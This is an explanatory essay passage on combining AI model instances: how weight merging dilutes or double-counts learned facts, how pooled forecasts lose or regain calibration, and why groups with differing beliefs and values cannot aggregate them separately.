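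Losing unshared knowledge helps when that knowledge is mistaken. Zaman and colleagues merged two tweet classifiers, one biased by the author's age and the other by the author's gender. On one measure, age bias fell from 0.185 to 0.063 and gender bias fell from 0.122 to 0.047, while accuracy dropped by less than a percentage point.

But averaging dilutes a fact in the same way if only one variant has learned it. Suppose ten variants start with a credence of 0.2 in approval, and one of them trains on an inspection report that justifies 0.8. If the other nine learn nothing relevant, averaging the ten updates raises the credence only to 0.25, whereas adding the updates in full would raise it to 0.8.

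### Which lone facts survive?

Some facts that only one variant has learned survive a merge. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, tried to find out which. They asked Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, 1,931 factual questions with eight options each, and it got 824 wrong. For each question it missed, they fine-tuned a separate variant on the Wikipedia page about the subject, and 639 of the variants then chose the right answer. They merged each of these 639 variants with 50 others picked at random, repeated this several times, and counted how often the merged model still answered that variant's question correctly.

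Some corrections survived more often than others, by more than chance could explain. The best predictor was whether the base model had given the right answer almost as much probability as its most probable wrong answer, in which case the correction survived more often. The size of the update and the difficulty of the Wikipedia text were poor predictors. The choice of partners also seemed to matter little, because the corrections that survived every merge did about equally well with any group of partners.

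The researchers found a similar pattern for whole tasks in 81 variants of another model, Mistral-7B, each of which had learned one task almost perfectly. The variants kept more of their skill after merging if the base model had already been good at the task.

The linear approximation offers an explanation. Suppose the base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and a wrong answer 0.32. The logarithm of their ratio is −0.06. If one variant's update adds 4 to this logarithm and the other 50 updates don't affect it, averaging all 51 adds 4/51 ≈ 0.08, which is just enough to put the right answer ahead. If the base model had given the two answers 0.05 and 0.60, the logarithm would be −2.5, and the one update would need to add about 127 to put the right answer ahead.

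The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Rahamim and colleagues got their main results with KNOTS, a merging method that aligns the updates with each other before combining them. They trained most of their variants with LoRA, which stores the update in a small set of extra numbers. When they used plain averaging on LoRA updates, which is closer to the calculation above, the trend disappeared. They think this may be because very few of the corrections in that test had in-between survival rates, which makes a trend hard to measure. The trend returned when they fine-tuned all the weights of a model and used plain averaging.

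None of these calculations depends on whether a belief is true, so merging favours what many variants have learned and what the base model already found plausible, even when it is false. Rahamim and colleagues tested only corrections towards the right answer, but an update towards a popular myth that the base model half believes should survive for the same reason. A correction that contradicts one of the base model's firm beliefs is more likely to fade, even though it may be the one the company needs most.

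A developer can compensate by giving some updates more weight. In a small test with four tasks, Rahamim and colleagues gave each update more weight the worse the base model had done at that update's task. The merged model kept more of its skill on the two hard tasks and lost little or nothing on the easy ones. To use this method, the developer has to know how well the base model does at each task, and still has to trust the variants that disagree with it.

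Other methods detect disagreement in the weights. *CORAM* (2026) observes that averaging across disagreements dilutes every parent's contribution. It flags the parts of each update that point away from the average, and either discards them or merges them separately. Discarding them protects what most parents agree on, but it also removes the findings of a lone parent that is right. *Domain-Adaptive Model Merging Across Disconnected Modes* (2026) argues that giving conflicting models less weight has the same problem. Its method merges the models, then trains the merged model to imitate the outliers on artificial examples.

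### Counting the same lesson twice

Adding updates in full protects facts that only one variant learned from dilution, but it counts anything that several variants learned several times. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this layer by layer in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*. The update to a layer is a table of numbers, which singular value decomposition splits into separate directions, each with a strength. Suppose three variants each have a strength of 1 in a shared direction and 1 in a direction of their own. Their sum has a strength of 3 in the shared direction and 1 in each of the others, so the shared direction dominates the merged model.

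To correct this, Li and colleagues calculate how much larger the merged update is than each variant's own update along a given direction:

s = 1 + (overlap with the other variants' updates)/(squared size of this variant's update)

They then divide the strength of that direction by the average of s across the variants. In the example, s is 3 for the shared direction, and the correction brings its strength back to 1. If all n updates are the same size and every pair has an overlap of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then s = 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The same divisor prevents double counting when copies' errors are correlated.

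When Li and colleagues merged models for eight image-recognition tasks by task arithmetic, the correction raised average accuracy from 68.9% to 81.9%, compared with 90.5% for the separate models. With 14 tasks, the uncorrected merge scored 46.4%, below the base model's 56.6%, and the correction raised it to 63.1%. The correction also improved merged language models, by 12 points on text classification for BERT and by six points on school maths for Llama 2 7B. Methods designed to reduce this kind of overlap gained less from it, with one going from 84.0% to 84.8% on the eight image tasks.

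Overlapping updates closely resemble double-counted evidence, but they show only that two variants learned similar things, not that they learned them from the same source. Two variants that read about different successful trials may have much the same updates as two that read about the same trial. Two separate trials justify a higher combined credence than one does, but a correction based only on the weights can't distinguish the two cases.

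Research on knowledge editing shows that the base model's own knowledge can also be counted more than once. An editing method corrects particular facts by calculating new weights directly, without ordinary training. In *CollabEdit*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) considered several organizations that edit their own copies of a model and combine the results without revealing the edits. Each organization's calculation balances its new facts against what the model already stores.

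Suppose a model has a single weight, its existing knowledge counts as 100 old observations, and each of ten organizations has 25 new ones. Each organization working alone divides its correction by 100 + 25 = 125. If they had pooled their observations, they would have divided by 100 + 250 = 350, so adding the ten updates makes the change 2.8 times too large. The merging rule that Zheng and colleagues derived multiplies each update by 125/350 before adding it, so the existing knowledge counts only once, as the prior does in the prior-corrected product. When the new facts are few compared with what the model already knows, the factor is close to 1 and plain addition works well, but the error from plain addition grows as edits accumulate.

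A merging rule also has to suit the editing method. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) applied the CollabEdit rule to updates from AlphaEdit, a method that confines each change to directions that shouldn't disturb existing knowledge. They divided 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten parties.

| Measure | All edits made in one place | Ten parties, merged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits that succeeded | 97.1% | 79.7% |
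| Accuracy on neighbouring facts | 64.4% | 60.2% |

The error arose mainly because the rule cancels a quantity that AlphaEdit doesn't use. A term for shared knowledge made the error worse, because it entered the calculation once for each party but once in the total, so the surplus grew with the number of parties. With a rule derived for AlphaEdit, both measures came close to the results of editing in one place.

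### What if the variants learned contradictory facts?

Most of these experiments merge models that learned different things, not contradictory things. The CollabEdit work by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to a direct test, examining conflicts in which two parties change the same fact to different answers before their models are merged. They warn that this undermines the edits and may reduce the success of editing overall. If the edits come in different rounds, they expect the later one to overwrite the earlier one. But *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that traces of the earlier edit can remain after contradictory edits to one model in sequence.

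Fine-tuning may behave differently from editing, and a success rate doesn't show how much probability the merged model gives to each answer. An experiment could test the linear approximation's predictions. Suppose a base model believes that the regulator will decide in June. One variant learns that the decision will come in July, and another learns that it will come in September.

| Month | Base | Variant A | Variant B | Average of updates | Full sum |
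| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| July | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| September | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Averaging makes June the most likely month again, even though both variants had learned that it was wrong. This happens because each variant gives the other's answer a lower probability than it gives June. Adding the updates in full instead leaves July and September tied. The tie seems better if both variants had good evidence against June, since the merged model would at least keep the one conclusion they shared.

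### When a merge collapses

Some merges fail so badly that asking which belief survived no longer makes sense. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged a maths specialist and a coding specialist, both built on Qwen2.5-7B. They used a milder form of averaging that applied only half of the average update. The table also includes PRISM, their method for preventing collapse.

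| Model | Average of six tests | School maths | Harder maths | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths specialist | 61.5% | 84.4% | 53.6% | 34.1% |
| Coding specialist | 64.8% | 81.8% | 41.4% | 59.8% |
| Averaged | 49.5% | 22.0% | 5.8% | 13.4% |
| PRISM | 67.8% | 81.4% | 30.2% | 51.2% |

The two specialists answered more than 80% of the school maths questions correctly, but the model made by merging them answered only 22% correctly. When Lee and colleagues applied the full average update, the merged model predicted ordinary text worse than if it had guessed at random among all its tokens, so the linear approximation is no use for a merge like this.

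Across 22 merges from four model families, seven were destructive and 15 were harmless, with nothing in between. Lee and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from the variance of the updates, a measure of how much the parents' changes to each weight differ. Their score is:

merge coefficient × √(average variance/number of parents)

Here the merge coefficient is the factor that multiplies the average update. Every merge that scored above a certain threshold was destructive, but two of the seven destructive merges scored below it. The researchers fixed the threshold before evaluating 14 of the merges, and they predicted 12 of those correctly. Counting how often the parents moved a weight in opposite directions, the kind of conflict TIES tries to settle, was misleading because harmless merges tended to have more of these conflicts.

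One of the merges that the score missed combined the coding specialist with its instruction-tuned version. The parents differed little from each other, so the score was low, but the merged model averaged 39.3%, compared with 68.1% for the base. Because the score measures only disagreement between the parents, it does not detect when both have moved far from the base in the same direction, much as agreement among copies does not rule out a shared mistake.

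Merging can also give worse results as the individual models improve. Lee and colleagues trained one variant of a smaller model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. Merging them after a billion tokens of training each did no harm. Further training at a higher learning rate improved both variants in their own fields, but the merged model then scored 20.3 points below the base model. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* describes the same pattern in image models, where longer fine-tuning first improves the merged model and then makes it much worse.

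PRISM averages the updates, sets almost all of the changes to zero and shrinks the rest, which leaves about 0.1% of them. In the maths and coding merge, this brought the six-test average back to 67.8%, but the base model scored 68.0%, and scaling every change down until the update was equally small gave 68.1%. PRISM did slightly better than the base model on a separate set of programming tests, so it kept some of what the specialists had learned. On harder maths, it scored 30.2%, compared with the maths specialist's 53.6%. PRISM prevents collapse largely by restoring the base model's beliefs.

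## Which ways of combining models keep their probabilities calibrated?

A panel, a debate or a merged model can give mostly right answers but misleading probabilities. This matters to a company that buys shares in a drug maker whenever the combined forecast gives its drug a 0.9 chance of approval, because the company expects about 90% of such drugs to be approved. The combined probabilities can be miscalibrated even when each instance is calibrated. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated.

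### Why averages are too cautious

Suppose two instances forecast whether each of many drugs will win approval, and half of the drugs do. Both instances are perfectly calibrated, read independent evidence, and always report either 0.8 or 0.2.

| Reports | How often | Average | Share that win approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 | 94% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 32% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 | 6% |

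The average is underconfident whenever the instances agree. Each instance alone has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but their average has an ECE of about 0.10.

A little algebra shows that this happens with any two calibrated instances that sometimes differ. Let y be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If an instance is calibrated, a share p of the claims to which it gives p are true, so the mean of y × p over all claims equals the mean of p². For the average a = (p₁ + p₂)/2 to be calibrated, the mean of y × a would have to equal the mean of a². Instead, the two differ:

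mean of (y × a) − mean of a² = mean of (p₁ − p₂)²/4

The right-hand side is zero only if the instances never disagree. Otherwise it is positive, so on the whole, claims with high averages come true more often than those averages imply, and claims with low averages less often.

The same quantity is also exactly how far the average's Brier score falls below the mean of the two individual scores. In the example it is 0.029, so averaging improves the score from 0.160 to 0.131, while the correct probabilities would score 0.118. Averaging therefore makes these forecasts more accurate but less calibrated.

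As shown earlier, averaging is still exactly right when a question has two possible readings, because each instance is then calibrated only for its own reading. Its report is overconfident as a forecast for the question the user meant to ask, and averaging adds the right amount of caution to correct this.

### When extremizing backfires

The usual remedy is extremizing, which moves the average away from 0.5, for example by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 2 corrects every row in the table above. An average of 0.8 (odds of 4) becomes 0.94 (odds of 16), 0.2 becomes 0.06, and 0.5 is unchanged. Ranjan and Gneiting's method passes the average through a similar S-shaped curve, which a developer fits to past forecasts.

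*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains why this works. Every forecast contains the prior as well as the forecaster's own evidence. Averaging two forecasts therefore counts the prior twice, which pulls the result too far towards the prior.

The forecast should therefore move away from the prior, which may not be 0.5. Suppose one in five drugs wins approval, and two instances with independent evidence both report 0.4. Both reports are above the prior of 0.2, so both instances found evidence in favour of approval, and the combined forecast should be 0.64. Squaring the odds instead lowers it to 0.31. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that the existing methods they reviewed either assume a prior of 0.5 or ignore the prior. In the two data sets they studied, 8.5% of home loans defaulted and 12.3% of used cars were defective.

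Shared evidence can make extremizing wrong even when the prior is one half. In an example from the same paper, two experts estimate the chance that the next borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, and each sees two past loans. The expert who sees two defaults reports 0.75, and the one who sees one default reports 0.5. The right combined estimate depends on whether they saw four different loans or had one in common.

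| Reports | Average | Four different loans | One loan in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 and 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

In the last case, the average is already too extreme. The first expert saw only defaults, so the loan they both saw must have been a default, and both reports include it. Counting it once leaves three loans and two defaults, which gives 0.60. Lichtendahl and colleagues call making the average less extreme "anti-extremizing". They add that statistical models often pick up similar features from the same training data. Copies of one language model have far more in common than such models do.

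Overconfident sources are another reason not to extremize. Suppose the two drug forecasters still lean the right way 80% of the time but report 0.94 and 0.06. When both report 0.94, the average is 0.94, which is now correct. Squaring the odds would raise it to 0.996. The company would then expect one refusal in 250 such drugs but see one in 17.

Experiments with language models have had mixed results. Alur and colleagues found in 2025 that adjusting their averaged forecasts in this way made their system as accurate as superforecasters, which fits their observation that models' forecasts tend to be too close to 0.5. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. Averaging ten runs improved its Brier score by 6.6%. But extremizing with a fixed power of √3 (about 1.7) made the score 1.7% worse, so a power that suits one model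 can evidently be wrong for its successor.

Extremizing also made related forecasts less consistent with each other. If three mutually exclusive outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising their odds to the power √3 changes the probabilities to 0.50, 0.19 and 0.08, which add up to only 0.77. Across Yuan and colleagues' questions, such inconsistencies grew by 28%.

Their own method uses such inconsistencies to improve the forecasts. For each question, a model writes related ones, such as the opposite outcome or a stricter version of the same event, and the forecaster answers them all separately. A small fine-tuned model then reads all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revises the forecasts together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced the inconsistencies by 82–90%. The Brier score improved by only 2.7% when the small model saw the probabilities without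 the reasoning, so most of the gain came from the reasoning, which pooling formulas don't use.

### Recalibrating after combining

Instead of guessing a power, a developer can fit one to questions with known answers. The standard method, Platt scaling, is a straight line in log-odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

An a above 1 makes forecasts more extreme, an a below 1 makes them more cautious, and b shifts them all towards yes or no. If two instances have independent evidence and a prior of 0.2, the right settings for their averaged log-odds are a = 2 and b = 1.39, which reproduce the prior-corrected product. The developer doesn't need to know these values in advance, because they can be estimated by fitting a and b to enough past questions.

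Averaging and recalibration serve different purposes. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) compared the two methods on forecasting questions. A single answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.104 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.119 for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Model | ECE, several answers averaged | ECE, one answer recalibrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.099 | 0.051 |
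| Qwen3-32B | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.148 | 0.094 |

Averaging three of Claude's answers barely changed its calibration but made Claude slightly better at telling true claims from false ones. The chance that a true claim got a higher probability than a false one rose from 72.3% to 73.6%. Platt scaling left this figure at 72.3% because it applies the same increasing function to every forecast, which keeps them in the same order.

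*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) also suggests that pooling has a benefit that rescaling can't provide. It compared single weaker models, rescaled by Platt scaling, with pairs of weaker models pooled using fitted weights. The best rescaled model matched the best pair in only two of 16 groups. However, the paper chose the best model and the best pair by their test scores, which favours pairs in any group that contains more pairs than models.

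One correction may not fit every kind of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a model that tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic data. The paper's correction uses the same a and b for all questions and adds a separate shift for each source. A shift can correct a lean towards yes or no, but if the model's probabilities for a source are too extreme in both directions, that source would need its own value of a.

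### How confident should a debate be?

After a debate between agents, a system usually reports only the winner's answer and confidence. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied how to combine the answers and confidence levels of two agents that debate for one round. They first recalibrated each agent's confidence using questions with known answers. An agent then kept its original answer unless the debate had raised its confidence by more than a fitted threshold.

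If the two agents ended with the same answer, the system added their log-odds. If they ended with different answers, it chose the more confident agent's answer and subtracted the other agent's log-odds. For the two drug instances, one with 0.8 for approval and the other with 0.7 for refusal, this rule gives approval a probability of 0.63, the same as the multiplicative pool.

This made the system overconfident, even though the inputs were calibrated. The agents had read each other's reasoning and often made the same mistakes, so adding their log-odds counted some evidence twice. Elahi and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the total by a discount w, which they also fitted to known answers:

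confidence in log-odds = w × (sum or difference of the agents' log-odds)

The fitted w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. The settings covered 30 pairs of models, five benchmarks, two measures of confidence and two versions of the method. With a discount of 0.65, two agents that each give an answer 0.8 have a joint confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 without the discount. In the rule for correlated errors, this discount corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between two agents.

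The discount reduced ECE without changing any answers. ECE fell from 0.100 to 0.055 when the system measured confidence by the probability of the generated text, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when it asked the agents how sure they were. The models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger groups or longer debates would need their own discounts.

### Disagreement as a warning

A pooled probability of 0.55 could mean that both instances are unsure or that two fairly confident instances disagree. Entropy can separate these cases. The entropy of a yes/no forecast is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 bits for a certain forecast and 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5. The entropy of an average splits exactly into two parts:

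entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

The disagreement term, or Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the individual forecasts lie from their average. It is 0 when all the forecasts are the same.

| Reports | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

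The three pairs have the same average but call for different responses. For the first pair, the company should gather more evidence. In the last pair, one instance rates approval as certain and the other rates it as very unlikely, so the company should find out what each has read before looking for new evidence.

In *CUSP*, Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used this split to predict when panels of models would be wrong about images. They sampled ten answers from each model, grouped the answers by meaning, and averaged each group's frequency across the models. The answer with the highest average became the panel's answer.

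| Models in the panel | Average single model | Majority vote | Pooled answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small open models | 66.3% | 71.9% | 79.3% |
| Large open models | 88.4% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Commercial models | 71.0% | 74.0% | 79.7% |

Pooling probably beat the vote because it used all ten samples, while the vote counted only each model's top answer. When a wrong answer narrowly beats the right one in a model's samples, the vote counts only the wrong answer, but the pool gives the right one almost as much weight.

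To test the uncertainty scores, Yu and colleagues calculated how often a wrong answer got a higher score than a right one, where chance is 50%. For panels of three open models, the entropy of the average worked best, at 76% for small models and 91% for large ones. For commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the disagreement term worked best, at 82%. The scores were much weaker in a system where three models described an image and a fourth used their descriptions to answer, since the fourth model could make its own mistakes. The entropy of the average reached 62% at best in that system.

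These percentages measure how well the scores rank answers, so a good result doesn't show that answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. A company could use the scores to decide which answers to check first, but it would need questions with known answers to turn the scores into calibrated probabilities.

*SCoOP* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2026) weights each model by the inverse of its entropy, so models that appear more confident count for more. For panels of three very large open models on science questions, its score ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 87% of the time, compared with 76% for a majority vote. But a model that gives the same answer ten times has an entropy of zero, so this formula gives it almost all the weight whether or not the answer is right. *CUSP* uses equal weights for this reason, and its scores improved more as panels grew.

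Neither score helps detect a falsehood that all the copies confidently believe. If ten copies all give a false claim a probability of 0.95, the disagreement is 0 and the entropy of the average is only 0.29 bits. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same mistakes, but the nine different models in Kohli's study were also sometimes unanimously wrong.

### Letting past outcomes settle the matter

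When two predictors disagree often enough, past outcomes can show which of them is wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turned this into a procedure for two predictors that cover the same large set of cases:

1. Find the cases where the predictors differ by more than some tolerance, and separate those where the first is higher from those where the second is higher.
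2. Take the larger group and measure how often the event actually happened in it.
3. Compare that frequency with each predictor's average forecast for the group, and shift the worse predictor's forecasts for the whole group by the size of its error.
4. Repeat until the predictors differ in only a small share of cases.

Suppose one variant of a model gives each drug in a large group of past drugs a 0.8 chance of approval, another variant gives each a 0.3 chance, and 70% of the drugs won approval. The first variant is off by 0.1 and the second by 0.4, so the second moves up to 0.7, which leaves a gap of 0.1 between them. Averaging the original forecasts would have given 0.55, which is further from the observed frequency than the first variant's 0.8.

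No single frequency can match both 0.3 and 0.8, so at least one of the two averages must be wrong by 0.25 or more. Correcting an average error always improves the overall Brier score, by the square of the error times the group's share of all cases. Within this group of drugs, the second variant's score improves by 0.4² = 0.16, from 0.37 to 0.21.

The procedure must also end, because a Brier score can't fall below 0. Suppose both predictors start with a score of 0.2 and continue as long as they differ by more than 0.2 in at least a tenth of cases. The larger group then contains at least a twentieth of all cases, and one predictor is off by at least 0.1 on it. Each correction therefore lowers a score by at least 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. The two scores start at a total of 0.4, so there can be at most 800 corrections. A correction of 0.4 on a group of that size lowers the score by 16 times as much,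 so there should usually be far fewer.

Roth and colleagues show that the method needs only a modest sample of cases, and that the sample's size doesn't depend on how complicated the predictors are. The method is therefore practical for language models, but only if the developer has past cases similar to the new one.

The predictors will still disagree about a few cases. Roth and colleagues suggest sending these to human experts, which is practical because there are so few. Small remaining gaps can matter too. If a company buys shares only when the predicted probability is above 0.6, forecasts of 0.59 and 0.61 lead to opposite decisions. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that makes the predictors agree on the best action as well as on the probability.

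Agreement reached this way is better supported than agreement through conversation, because every step has to improve the forecasts' fit to the outcomes. But Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. If two forecasters both give rain a probability of 0.5 every day, and it rains on half the days, the procedure has nothing to correct, even though a third forecaster who could tell wet days from dry ones would show that both had more to learn. For the same reason, two copies that share a false belief will never discover it by comparing their forecasts.

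### Restoring calibration by merging

Merging can also change calibration, and one kind of merge improves it. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests and behave acceptably. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found that this severely damages calibration. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, instruction tuning raised the ECE of the open model Gemma-3-12B from 0.02 to 0.53 and slightly lowered its accuracy. All seven models in the main comparison became much less calibrated. On a set of hard science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

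The researchers then merged each tuned model with its base model. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B, where the merge coefficient is the tuned model's share. It also includes an instruction-following test and a safety score for avoiding toxic text, where higher is better.

| Merge coefficient | Accuracy | ECE | Follows instructions | Toxicity safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
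| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An equal merge of the base and tuned models had half the tuned model's ECE and was more accurate than either. To a linear approximation, averaging the models' weights averages their log-odds, which explains the fall in confidence. If the base model gives an answer a probability of 0.6 and the tuned model gives it 0.98, averaging their log-odds gives 0.90. We might expect the gain in accuracy from an ensemble whose two members make partly different mistakes, but Hu and colleagues say they have no formal theory of it.

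They also tried coefficients above 1, which push the weights past the tuned model and so resemble extremizing. Calibration got worse, and the model's score for following instructions dropped from 75.4% at a coefficient of 1.1 to 10.3% at 2.

Merging makes the model much more toxic. Mixing in only a tenth of the base model lowered the safety score from 86.4 to 58.2, and an equal merge was no safer than the base model. The same one-tenth mix lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its base model's 60.3. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. Hu and colleagues argue that merging creates no new danger for the public, since anyone can already download the base model. But a company that wants to offer the merged model to customers would still have to deal with its toxicity.

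Such a company could recalibrate the tuned model's outputs instead. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's log-odds by one fitted number, wouldn't change its answers or its safety training. But it needs questions with known answers for each task and can't make the model more accurate, whereas merging needs no new data and sometimes improves accuracy.

### Why overconfident specialists merge better

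In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) found that merging calibrated models produced worse results than merging overconfident ones. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, into eight specialists for tasks such as recognising cars or traffic signs. They trained a second set with label smoothing, which teaches a model to give the right answer slightly less than full probability. Before merging, both sets were right about 90% of the time.

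| Merging method | Ordinary specialists | Less confident specialists | Less confident, after *DisTaC* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task arithmetic | 70.4% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| TIES | 74.0% | 54.5% | 68.7% |
| TSVM | 83.3% | 60.7% | 81.5% |

The less confident specialists merged much worse. In a separate test, a little label smoothing made overconfident specialists well calibrated, but even that lowered accuracy after merging. *DisTaC* fixes this by briefly training each specialist to give the same answers with more confidence. The extra training improved results for six of the seven merging methods on this model and made the other slightly worse.

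The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of merge. Hu and colleagues combined two models that had both learned to answer the same questions. The base model's uncertainty was justified, so including it improved the probabilities. In a merge of eight specialist models, only one has been trained on any given task. The updates from the other seven dilute what it learned and may push the merged model towards a wrong answer.

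Merging is less likely to change a specialist's answer when the specialist is confident. Suppose the base model is undecided between two labels for an image, and a merge averages the updates from eight specialists. A specialist that gives the right label a probability of 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9, of which about 0.86 remains after averaging. One that gives it 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, of which only 0.27 remains. If the other seven updates shift the average by 0.5 towards the wrong label, the first merged model still favours the right label, giving it a probability of 0.59, but the second favours the wrong one.

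In this example, merging lowers the specialist's confidence from 0.999 to 0.59, so calibrating the specialist first would not have made the merged model calibrated. Yoshida and colleagues therefore advise developers to merge specialists while they are still overconfident, then calibrate the merged model. They tested only classification, where a developer can easily compare probabilities with right answers. To calibrate the merged model, the developer would need examples from all eight tasks, since a correction fitted to cars may not suit traffic signs.

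## Can agents that differ in both beliefs and values become one coherent agent?

A company can pool and recalibrate its instances' probabilities and still not know what to do, because the instances may have different values. Economists have long studied whether a group whose members differ in both beliefs and values can act like a single rational agent.

### Adding up utilities

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under standard decision theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose two instances advise on whether to build a factory before the regulator rules on a drug. Both give approval a probability of 0.5 and waiting a utility of 0.

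| Instance | Build, drug approved | Build, drug refused | Expected utility of building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, which cares most about patients | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| B, which cares most about avoiding waste | 4 | −6 | −1 |

A wants to build and B wants to wait. With equal weights, building has an expected utility of 1.5 for the pair, so they should build. If B has 90% of the weight, the expected utility falls to −0.5 and they should wait.

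In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that a group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it meets two conditions. The first is that the members and the group all maximize expected utility using the same probabilities. The second is that the group respects unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle. This means the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do, and is indifferent whenever they all are.

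The weighted sum follows because unanimity makes the group's expected utility depend only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a fair coin between two options gives every member, and the group, the average of the two options' expected utilities. Only a weighted sum (plus a constant) preserves this averaging for every possible mixture of options.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights or put the members' utilities on a common scale, so multiplying all of B's utilities by ten would describe B equally well but change the total. One possible convention, used in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), is to rescale each member's utilities so that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is the same for everyone.

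### Why different beliefs cause trouble

Now suppose that A thinks the drug has a 0.3 probability of winning approval and B thinks it has a 0.8 probability. A cares only about a cancer charity, and B cares only about a heart charity. A donor will give a grant to one of these charities and offers two plans for deciding which. Under plan 1, the heart charity gets the grant if the drug wins approval, and the cancer charity gets it otherwise. Plan 2 swaps the two charities.

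| | Credence in approval | Utility of cancer grant | Utility of heart grant | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Averages | 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.775 |

Both instances prefer plan 1, but an agent with their average credence and average utilities prefers plan 2. Averaging beliefs and values separately can therefore override a unanimous preference.

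No cleverer formula avoids this. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered procedures that meet three conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on their values.
- If the members all hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group never chooses an option when every member prefers another.

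They proved that the group's beliefs must then copy one member's. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) explains a 1995 theorem by the same author that doesn't require separate aggregation, only that the group maximize expected utility and respect unanimity (the Pareto principle). Under some technical conditions, the only rules that meet these requirements with the weaker form of the Pareto principle copy one member's beliefs or one member's values, and no rule meets them with the stronger form.

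Bets that matter to only one member show where the conflict comes from. Suppose the cancer charity would gain $100 if the regulator refuses the drug and lose $100 if it approves. A expects a gain of $40 and B doesn't care, so the group should accept. If the group values money for the cancer charity at all, its credence in approval can't be above 0.5. The reverse bet for the heart charity appeals to B, so the group's credence can't be below 0.5 either. Varying the stakes tightens these limits until bets for the cancer charity require a credence of exactly 0.3 and bets for the heart charity require exactly 0.8. The group can avoid this contradiction only by giving one charity no weight.

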